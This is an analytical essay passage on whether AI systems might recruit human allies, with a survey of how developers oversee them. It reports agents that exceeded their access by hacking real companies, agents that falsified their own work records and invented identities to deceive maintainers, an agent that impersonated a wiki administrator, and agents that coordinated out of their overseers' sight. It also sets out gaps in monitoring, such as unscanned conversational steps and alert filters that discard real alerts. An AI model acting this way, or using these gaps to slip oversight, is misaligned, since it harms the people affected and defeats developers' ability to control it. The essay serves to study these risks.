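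An ethical experiment could measure both rates. Researchers would hire adults for a week of online work in teams of three. Each team would have an AI assistant and a rival team, and every member would promise to keep the team's access code secret. Midway through the week, the researchers would announce that they were about to replace the assistant. One member of each team would then get a private request for the code, so that the assistant could keep running. Anyone who handed it over would break a promise and put the team's bonus at risk, because the researchers would discover one breach in four.

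The researchers would vary who made the request. In some teams the assistant would ask openly on its own behalf. In others it would pose as a human colleague, or a real person would ask. Comparing these teams would show whether people are more willing to help an AI when they don't know it is one. The requester could offer money, plead, or falsely claim that the rival team had already agreed. Some teams would receive the request together, to show how a group decides. The researchers would also count how many people reported the request, and would tell some of the deceived participants the truth to see whether they stopped helping.

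An experiment would need to approach about 435 people with each version of the request to detect an increase from 5% to 10% in the share who hand over the code. Including their teammates, that is about 1,300 participants per version. Testing several versions would cost more than most psychology experiments, but the comparison of AI with expert persuaders involved more than 7,000 people.

Participants would have to agree beforehand that some messages during the week might be false or ask them to break the rules. The code would open nothing of value, a person would check the AI's messages before they went out, and everyone would receive the full bonus. The AI would make no threats and use no private information. The researchers would also need to talk to participants afterwards. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, 13 people felt tricked when they learned they would not have to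 hit a robot, and some called themselves gullible or stupid. People who had betrayed their teammates could feel worse, so the researchers should never tell the team who did it.

The warning about false messages would make participants more suspicious than people usually are at work, and no ethical experiment can put someone's career at stake. But the researchers could vary the stakes by setting the bonus at £5 for some teams and £50 or £200 for others. If participants became much less willing to hand over the code as the bonus rose, the high success rates with petitions would be a poor guide to recruitment. If their willingness barely fell, laboratories would have more reason to worry about their own staff.

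## What AI systems and their users have done so far

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into real companies, used public websites without permission and lied to real people. Nobody had told them to do this. They also asked for a lot of help, mostly from one another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident took place in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under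 a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, a highly capable model that it used only for internal research drove most of the attack.

Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a hacking exercise. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents soon worked out how to produce the data anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without doing any of this.

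The helpers that the agents recruited were other agents. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. It made some long-running agents "recruiters", which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own scores. One recruiter argued that the other agent had nothing to lose, that its sacrifice would save hundreds, and that it should "please honor commit", an appeal to consistency that a human recruiter might also use. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments.

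Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers.

Wijk and colleagues don't report any attempt to recruit a person. The agents used login details they found exposed online and ran code on a hacked cloud server that someone else was renting, but the people affected were victims rather than allies. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents also faked some records of their own actions. Wherever the investigators found reasoning about this, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than a human reader.

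The investigation could have missed an agent approaching a person. It focused on a single week, and the questions OpenAI agreed to covered cooperation between copies of the models but not contact with people. The investigators also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they said these tools were often unreliable. Still, they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so a sustained effort to win people over would probably have shown up.

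AI agents have tried to get help from other agents. The Center for AI Safety traces the messaging to May, when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed and the model tried to ask other models for it. OpenAI noticed the wider problem on 4 July, after agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems. It removed the agents' message board, but they built another within days.

Davidson and Finnveden disagree over whether AIs planning a takeover would side with each other or with people. Davidson doubted that AIs could trust one another without courts or contracts. These agents cooperated readily, and some gave up their own chance of success, but this is only weak evidence against him because many of them were copies of the same model and all were trying to beat the same scorer. AIs from rival companies, with different goals and control of the world to divide, would have much more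 to disagree about.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes Cotra's judgment that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier. The takeover she has in mind would start with agents gaining control of the AI company itself. The agents would need people to keep supplying computers and handing over work, but they would not have to recruit anyone, because employees already do both.

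### An administrator's name on an old wiki

In the spring, OpenAI agents had used a German programming wiki called DSEwiki to cooperate in much the same way. Over six weeks, agents using 3,700 self-chosen names posted about 18,000 messages there, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They shared test answers and ways to get around their restrictions. TechSpot reports that outside researchers uncovered the posts only in late August. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had already known about the posts but had not told the public.

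On 26 May, some of the agents began editing under the name of a human administrator of the wiki. In at least one case they created an account with the same name except for one letter, which they replaced with a Cyrillic lookalike. The researchers who found this, whom Moody quotes, could not say why the agents did it. An administrator's name could have made other people less likely to delete the messages. Anyone who left them alone for that reason would have been an unwitting ally, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

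A group of volunteers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class, though Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most finds consist of a handful of posts and that much of the activity remains unconfirmed. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten*, stresses that this was not a successful hack. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). In these cases too, the known activity involved websites and servers,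 not a campaign to win people over.

### Invented supporters

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has documented the clearest attempt by an AI to get people to help it, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude invented a user to vouch for its code. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks on which seven models attempted a hacking challenge in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

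In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* also reports that the agent posted endorsements from accounts it controlled and timed them to look like independent opinions. It also emailed developers under invented names. When a member of the public pointed out the harmful code, the agent altered the record of its work and said it had included the code by accident. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

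The agent therefore sought human help on its own initiative, but only to complete the challenge. It didn't tell people its aims or offer them anything in return, so it was looking for unwitting allies. Its invented supporters created the appearance of agreement, and it didn't exploit any quarrel between people, so its approach was almost the opposite of divide and rule.

AISI's own choices made the behaviour more likely. It gave the agents internet access, switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI does not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The case shows that an agent can do this without being asked,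 but it provides little evidence about how often agents would, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort.

In its findings, published in early August, AISI noted that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents then public had not involved deceiving people. The wiki case, which came to light a month later, weakens that distinction. The distinction still holds for the four incidents that Anthropic has assessed in its own models. These occurred during hacking tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but had mistakenly been connected to the internet.

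### Two agents with a grievance

Some agents have complained publicly. In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors blocked an agent named Tom for running an unapproved bot. In a post titled *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), Tom accepted the block as fair but objected that editors then asked who controlled it and whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, and barely mentioned the edits themselves. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another post, in which Tom complained of being questioned about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own topics.

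Tom's posts read like an appeal for sympathy, but they contained no call to action. An agent called MJ Rathbun had gone further a month earlier. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected the agent's code because the project reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published an article that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity. Shambaugh later estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent.

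This is the closest any of these agents came to exploiting a human conflict. Programmers were already arguing about whether to accept code written by AI, and the agent's article gave one side someone to defend and someone to blame. The agent's anonymous operator later said that nobody had told it to write the article, but the operator had given it a combative personality and told it to stand its ground. Readers who agreed with the agent did nothing to help it beyond commenting, and Matplotlib did not accept the code.

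Claw Times lists the Rathbun case among nearly 700 cases of AI misconduct that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected for the six months to March 2026. The think tank found that the rate of such cases had risen fivefold. It gathered them from users' posts on X, so part of the increase could reflect more people using agents or complaining about them. Most of the misconduct the study is known for, such as deleting files or ignoring commands, does not require a human accomplice.

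### The campaigns for GPT-4o

People have also taken an AI's side without any AI asking them to. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, often under the slogan "keep4o". Some relied on the model for work, and others described it as a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time permanently, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that share could have meant several hundred thousand people. About 20,000 people signed a petition to keep the model. Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first campaign and found that private disappointment turned into collective protest largely because OpenAI had given people no choice.

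Nobody has shown that GPT-4o organised any of this, and customers are entitled to complain when a company withdraws a product they like. Still, users got a company to reverse the withdrawal of a model in less than a week, without a plan. The second campaign failed, so loyal users can't always do this. They were also opposing a commercial decision. A government that ordered a shutdown for safety reasons might be harder to persuade, though it would also face users who doubted its reasons.

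GPT-4o's behaviour probably contributed to its users' loyalty. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made the model flatter users excessively, a problem the company attributed partly to training on their thumbs-up ratings. Training that rewards whatever users like could produce a model that people campaign to save, even though nobody at OpenAI intended this. A misaligned AI could gain defenders in the same way without planning to.

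### Messages for chatbot personas

In some cases the AI's role is harder to dismiss. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found that from about April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a character with a name and a spiritual message. These characters had a lot in common, including a fascination with spirals, although most of their users didn't know each other.

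Lopez reports that the personas persuaded their users to do things that benefited the personas. Users posted prompts she calls seeds, meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. They also posted texts meant to end up in the training data of future models, so that the persona could return. Some published manifestos for AI rights, and some passed coded messages between chatbots without being able to read them. The users seldom got anything out of this except the relationship. Many had a history of mental illness, heavy drug use or a strong interest in mysticism, but most did not appear to be psychotic.

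If Lopez is right, this is the only case in this record where AI systems got real people to keep working for them. The users also saw themselves as allies of an AI with wishes of its own. But it's doubtful that the personas had goals, in the sense of choosing actions for their predicted results. A chatbot trained to please could have been playing along with a user who wanted a mystical companion. And personas that produced seeds would have spread further than those that didn't, even if, like chain letters, they had no goal of spreading.

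The practical effect could be similar either way, since the users did the copying and posting. Their results were modest. No company or state is known to have changed a decision because of these personas, except through whatever they added to the first campaign for GPT-4o. Lopez found her cases by searching public forums, so they can't be used to estimate what share of chatbot users behave like this.

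### AI rights groups and people who welcome a successor

People can care about the welfare of AI systems without being loyal to any of them. Many philosophers think some future AI systems might be conscious, and Anthropic has let some Claude models end abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare. Someone with this concern may want AI companies to do more research or avoid causing suffering, and may oppose an AI takeover as much as anyone else. People who believe AIs can be wronged may even be better placed to offer AIs the kind of deals that Carlsmith and Redwood Research propose.

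Michael Samadi, a businessman in Texas, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights with a ChatGPT character called Maya. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that the chatbot had appeared to encourage the group's creation and had helped choose its name. At the time, the group had three human and seven AI members. It says it wants to protect AIs from deletion and forced obedience, in case any of them are conscious. As with Lopez's personas, it's unclear how much of the initiative came from the AI and how much from the user.

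The group is tiny, but it is part of a larger dispute. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against treating AI systems as legal persons, and people will probably argue more about this as AI systems become more lifelike. An AI that wanted allies could take up this cause, which already has sincere supporters and opponents. Apart from the complaints of agents like Tom and Rathbun, there is no sign so far that any AI has tried to exploit it.

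A few people go further and would welcome AI systems that replaced humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, has argued that people should prepare for such a succession instead of resisting it. In June 2025, about 100 people attended an event in San Francisco about what would make an AI a "worthy successor" to humanity. Its organiser, Daniel Faggella, has said he does not want to rush towards one. Most people with such views care which AI takes over, and they might not accept one that had deceived its testers. There are no good figures for how many people hold these views, though the number who work at AI companies would matter more than the total.

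### Agents that hire people

An AI can pay strangers to do small jobs without needing their sympathy. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker unwittingly helped it by giving it the answer. But the testers had chosen the goal, given the model some hints and used the website on its behalf.

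Since February 2026, a site called RentAHuman has let AI agents hire people for errands and other physical tasks. Within weeks, it claimed to have hundreds of thousands of people available, but far fewer seem to have found work. Reece Rogers, a journalist who signed up to report on the site for Wired, earned nothing, and most of the jobs he came across were publicity for AI companies. People had set up the agents that were hiring and chosen their goals.

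An agent can also raise money from people who don't know they are helping it. In an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, an agent called Cass tried to sell mugs to save itself (Human Resources Director, *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself*, 2026). A customer who buys a mug because it looks nice has no reason to ask what the seller will do with the money. But the experiment set up Cass's need to survive, so it isn't evidence that agents left to themselves would start a business to pay for their servers.

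### Fronts with unwitting staff

Governments already combine AI with unwitting helpers. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation, a covert attempt to shape opinion under a false identity. The operators had set up a supposed research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge documents, which they passed off as leaks. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them.

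An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The editors who accepted these articles were unwitting allies too. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which apparently got little attention. If OpenAI's account is right, the operations did better when they relied on the credibility of real institutions than when they simply produced more text.

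Propagandists were using fake online identities to recruit people before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Facebook and the FBI exposed Peace Data, a Russian news site that had hired freelance journalists, some of them American. Its editors were invented people with computer-generated profile photographs. The freelancers dealt with them by email and wrote articles that they mostly believed in. An AI could have done all of the editors' work without giving the freelancers any more reason to be suspicious.

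Humans with state backing planned both 2026 operations, so neither is evidence that an AI would choose such a plan or carry it out well. The Latin American centre also needed premises and a payroll, which are hard to arrange online. An AI would have to find a first accomplice to arrange these, as whoever ran the Wagner accounts found Dylan Earl.

### Has any case put the parts together?

No case on record fully matches the route to power that Shulman describes, in which a misaligned AI seeks help from people on its own initiative, gets it, and gains power by using their conflicts with others.

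| Case | Who took the initiative | Who helped | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | AI agents | Hundreds of other AI agents | Human helpers |
| False identities in AISI's test | An AI agent | Nobody | A person who agreed, and a human conflict |
| Rathbun's article | An AI agent with a combative persona | Readers who defended it online | Help beyond sympathy |
| GPT-4o campaigns | Users | Users | A request from the AI |
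| Chatbot personas | Unclear | Users who spread their messages | A clear goal, and any gain in power |
| Latin American research centre | Russian operators | Local staff | An AI acting for itself |

Neither of the two closest cases clearly shows an AI deliberately gaining human allies. The agent in AISI's test clearly tried to recruit someone but failed, while the chatbot personas, which did have willing helpers, may not have had any intentions. An AI that did both would need to be as purposeful as the agent and have users as devoted as the personas' helpers. Such agents and users already exist, and some people use the same company's models both as companions and as agents. However, the agent was trying to finish a test, which is a far more limited goal than controlling a country.

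The agents wanted higher scores, and they may have left people alone mainly because other agents could help with that faster than any person could. An agent that wanted to stay in operation for years would need electricity, money and legal cover, which other agents can't provide by themselves. The record of 2026 is therefore better evidence of how agents pursue small goals than of whose help they would seek for larger ones.

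The result of AISI's test also depended on a few alert people. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, decided the outcome. Software maintainers have learned to distrust code from strangers, but someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year has much less reason to be on guard. If a model like GPT-4o had privately asked its users to object to its withdrawal, the protest could have looked the same to outsiders, and only the users and anyone able to read their conversations would have known about the request.

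## What present oversight could detect

When a chatbot privately asks its user for a favour, the developer is often the only outsider who could read the request. Its staff may not read it, because the monitoring that developers have publicly described mostly targets sabotage, theft of model weights and misuse by customers. Recruitment could also leave traces in bank records, cloud accounts, public campaigns and the conduct of states, but the people who monitor these are usually looking for something else.

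### Tests on the model

Before releasing a model, developers run alignment audits, in which they put it through many staged situations and look for deception, sabotage or hidden goals. An audit could catch a model that readily asks a simulated employee to break the rules, but would be less likely to catch one that recognised the test.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. The audit had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested there was more to find. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. But this is less reassuring about recruitment, since a new ally may do nothing noticeable for months.

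How well tests can detect secret loyalties depends on how much access the testers have. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it failed. A ministry that buys access to a model has much the same access as the team that failed. A loyalty to one person might also be harder to detect than the hidden aim, which affected many of the model's ordinary answers, because the loyalty might have no visible effect until that person asked for something.

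Persuasion experiments measure how a model can change people's opinions, but developers also need to know whether it could manipulate their own staff. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) proposes a framework for arguing that a company is safe from such manipulation. The company would have to show that its model can't manipulate employees, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The first is already hard to argue for a model that out-persuades elite debaters. The third depends on the same audits that METR doubted, so the company would have to rely heavily on safeguards.

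Even a good audit result is hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. A high score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks. Developers also rely on AI models to read test records, because there are too many for people to read. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, some models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, so the AI reviewers need checking too.

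### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Its central claim is that the models are unlikely to be able to plan or act against their developer without leaving evidence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company raised the rating from very low because of recent hacking incidents.

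Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

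If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve. It may already be weaker for recruitment than for sabotage. An AI that wins over an engineer doesn't have to defeat the company's security by itself, because the engineer already has access.

Anthropic also published the August report before examining the transcripts of the AISI test, in which its model invented people to win over a software maintainer. The company published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. The clearest known attempt by an AI to recruit people therefore contributed little to the company's rating or to METR's review of it.

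The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and because the company had the right to veto the review's publication or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Outsiders have since gained better access. In the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team. Anthropic gave them company computers and desks, and has no veto over their risk analysis.

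Giving METR better access does not always give everyone else better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other researchers therefore can't fully check those conclusions.

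### Records of contact with staff

Engineers at an AI company talk to AIs all day, so contact with one is not suspicious in itself. An investigator would have to look at what the AI asked the engineers to do.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's automated monitors cover much of its staff's work with coding agents, and researchers read about 50 of the resulting transcripts a week. But the monitors skip any step in which the model doesn't use a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file, because Anthropic reasons that such a step can't be dangerous. Mowshowitz objects that the model could be using it to persuade the user. Anthropic's reasoning is sensible for most sabotage, since the model has to do something to cause damage, but a model recruiting a person only has to talk, and the person can then act on its behalf.

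Anthropic stores most of the conversations that its monitors skip, so investigators could return to them after a tip. How much they found would depend on having something easy to search for. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting records for METR, it discovered a fourth, which had happened in January.

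The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Recruitment has no similar sign to scan for, because a request for improper help can use the same words as a request for ordinary help. A model would have to judge many more of the conversations and know what the employee was allowed to do.

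Insider-risk programmes monitor employees for signs such as unusual downloads, sudden wealth or undeclared foreign contacts. Since 2011, a presidential order has required US agencies that handle classified information to run them. An employee who helped an AI out of sympathy would show no sudden wealth, as was true of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, and wouldn't need to meet a foreign handler.

Anthropic plans to combine the two kinds of monitoring by keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Investigators could then compare what a model said to an engineer with what the engineer did afterwards. But the company has promised to do this only by the time its models reach a certain threshold for automating research, and its staff would have to accept software recording nearly everything they do at work.

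### Why most flagged people would be innocent

Suppose an AI has recruited 5 of a company's 5,000 staff. The company runs a check that catches 80% of recruits and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The check flags 4 of the recruits and misses the fifth. It also flags about 50 of the other 4,995 people, so most of the people it flags are not recruits.

| Check | Recruits flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of suspects who are guilty |
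|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Catches only 20% of recruits | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent staff | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Original check, then an equally accurate second check on the suspects | 3.2 on average | 0.5 on average | 86% |

The check could perform as poorly as in the second row if the AI recruited people with no debts, grudges or odd habits. The last row is the most encouraging, but that result depends on the two checks' errors being unrelated. An engineer who works at night and downloads a lot of data for good reasons could fail both.

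The check would flag about 50 people even if the AI had recruited nobody, so a list that long isn't evidence of a plot. Suspending everyone on it would give about 50 innocent employees a grievance, which could make some of them easier to recruit.

Monitoring an AI's own behaviour involves the same trade-off. Anthropic filters the alerts from its monitors before anyone reads them. Mowshowitz reports that the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real alerts. Without it, the researchers would have far more alerts than they could read.

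### Payments, contracts and computing power

Banks verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks could notice stolen money or large transfers with no business purpose, but they would be more likely to miss regular payments from a real company for plausible work. Finding out who controls such a company has also become harder, because in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American firms to report their real owners.

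A cloud provider sees who pays and how much computing power they use, but often can't see what they run. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Such a rule would create a useful record of customers, but its reports would cover training, and an escaped AI might only need to run an existing model.

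AI developers can monitor their own computers more easily than outside ones. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic notes that many of its staff could notice unexplained use of its chips because computing power is so valuable, but it counts this as only a weak protection. The company also thought that a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 on outside computers might shut down for lack of money, but a faction could pay its bills. An unexplained sponsor is therefore worth looking for, though the cloud provider, the bank and the developer would each see only part of the arrangement.

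### Influence on public opinion

AI developers catch some influence operations and hacking groups among their own customers. Anthropic (2026) describes in a September report how its threat team found and disrupted a series of cyber operations over six months, some by suspected state-backed groups. OpenAI exposed the Russian and Iranian operations in much the same way. These teams investigate people who misuse a model through an account, so they would have no account to ban if an AI ran a campaign from its own servers.

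Social media companies look for signs of coordination, such as accounts that share a device or post identical text. An AI could make every post different, but the accounts might still show patterns in when they appeared and whom they supported. Such signs are also weak evidence when real people are involved. Many of GPT-4o's defenders, for example, posted the same slogan because they agreed with it.

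Fewer officials now look for foreign influence campaigns in the United States. In early 2025, the government disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. Much of the work falls to companies, journalists and volunteers. Outsiders can miss even public messages for months, as they did with those on the German wiki.

### What developers have agreed to look for

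Large AI developers publish safety frameworks listing the dangers they test for, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and said it would deal with the risk by other means, such as rules for users. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, with a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The threshold is mainly about people misusing a model, so testing against it wouldn't necessarily reveal whether a model had begun to influence people for its own ends.

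Anthropic's risk reports consider a model that influences officials. The February report describes "decision sabotage" in major governments, in which a model shapes the information that reaches decision-makers to further its own interests. Anthropic thought governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk outside AI developers.

Anthropic largely ruled this danger out because it had found no consistent goals that would lead Claude Opus 4.6 to attempt it. But it had run only "a few very lightweight assessments" for government use, and it admitted that it can monitor customers much less closely than its own staff. It expected users to have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations, but that would not help against a slanted recommendation that made sense. Anthropic said it would reconsider its conclusions if it learned that a major government relied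 heavily on any AI model for important decisions.

The August report keeps the same eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaged research, stolen weights and skewed government decisions. None is specifically about recruiting people, though the report's general definition of the threat covers manipulating an organisation's decision-making. An AI's human helpers could contribute to several of the routes, but a company that checks each route separately might not ask who had helped.

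Some of the rules for the models that staff use are even weaker. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an objection from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that a second framework, which Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's staff may be the first people its strongest models could try to influence, and one of those models is for internal use only.

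The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers manipulation more directly. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who accept its safety chapter must assess four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

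That definition fits an AI that misleads a minister, but it fits less well if the minister knowingly accepts a deal from the AI, because nobody has distorted the minister's beliefs. The code's section on loss of control could still apply, since it covers models that seek power or resist correction. Developers assess their own models under the code, and Meta has refused to sign it.

### When developers must report an incident

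California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as a reportable incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Loss of control over a model also counts if it causes death or injury.

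A developer would probably have to report a model that enlisted an engineer to disable its monitoring. The law is less clear about a model that persuaded a foreign official to offer it servers, if it never deceived its developer and nobody was hurt. A developer could decide that the second case was worrying but not reportable.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Under the EU code, the deadline depends on the harm. Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights to outside computers.

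A short reporting deadline helps only after somebody notices the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents and protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose work involves these risks. A receptionist or contractor who saw something might have less protection than a safety researcher.

Officials also depend on how a company describes what happened. Calvin criticised Anthropic for a letter to Congress that called its models' break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retracted this description, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. The testers had connected the models to the internet by mistake, but this doesn't explain why the models attacked real systems once they had access. To judge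 the reason for themselves, officials need the transcripts as well as a summary.

### Signs that a state has an AI ally

Intelligence agencies can photograph data centres from space, follow shipments of chips and estimate how much electricity a site uses. They might notice if a country that lagged in AI suddenly began to build very fast. They would have more trouble finding out whether the country was sheltering an escaped AI, had stolen designs from a rival or had made progress on its own.

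After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. If an AI approached one of the governments, that government could use such a channel to warn the other, which might otherwise mistake its precautions for preparations for an attack.

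But neither government has to use the channel or answer when the other does. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. The new channel also connects only two countries, and an escaped AI might prefer to approach North Korea or Russia, both of which Shulman mentioned as possible partners.

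### Unaware helpers, silent factions and disbelieving rivals

An unwitting ally who thinks a request came from a colleague has no wrongdoing to confess, so they will answer an investigator's questions honestly and may even defend the request. An organisation can instead verify who sent it. Before anyone exports model weights, changes a shutdown procedure or hands over a large amount of computing power, a second employee could confirm the request with the supposed sender, in person or on a number already on file.

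If a company handled 200 such requests a week and each took 15 minutes to confirm, the procedure would take 50 hours of work a week, more than one full-time job. Urgent repairs would be delayed, and remote workers would find the procedure harder to follow than people in the office. It would also fail if a real colleague had been fooled first and sincerely confirmed the request, so the second employee would need to know what the request was for.

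A faction that benefits from an AI's help has a reason not to report it. A company might lose its lead over a competitor, and a ministry might lose the technology that protects it from an enemy. But the faction's members may want different things, and the law could offer immunity to the first person who reveals a secret deal with an AI. US antitrust prosecutors have used a similar rule since 1993. They offer immunity to the first company in a price-fixing cartel that confesses, so every member has to fear that another will go first.

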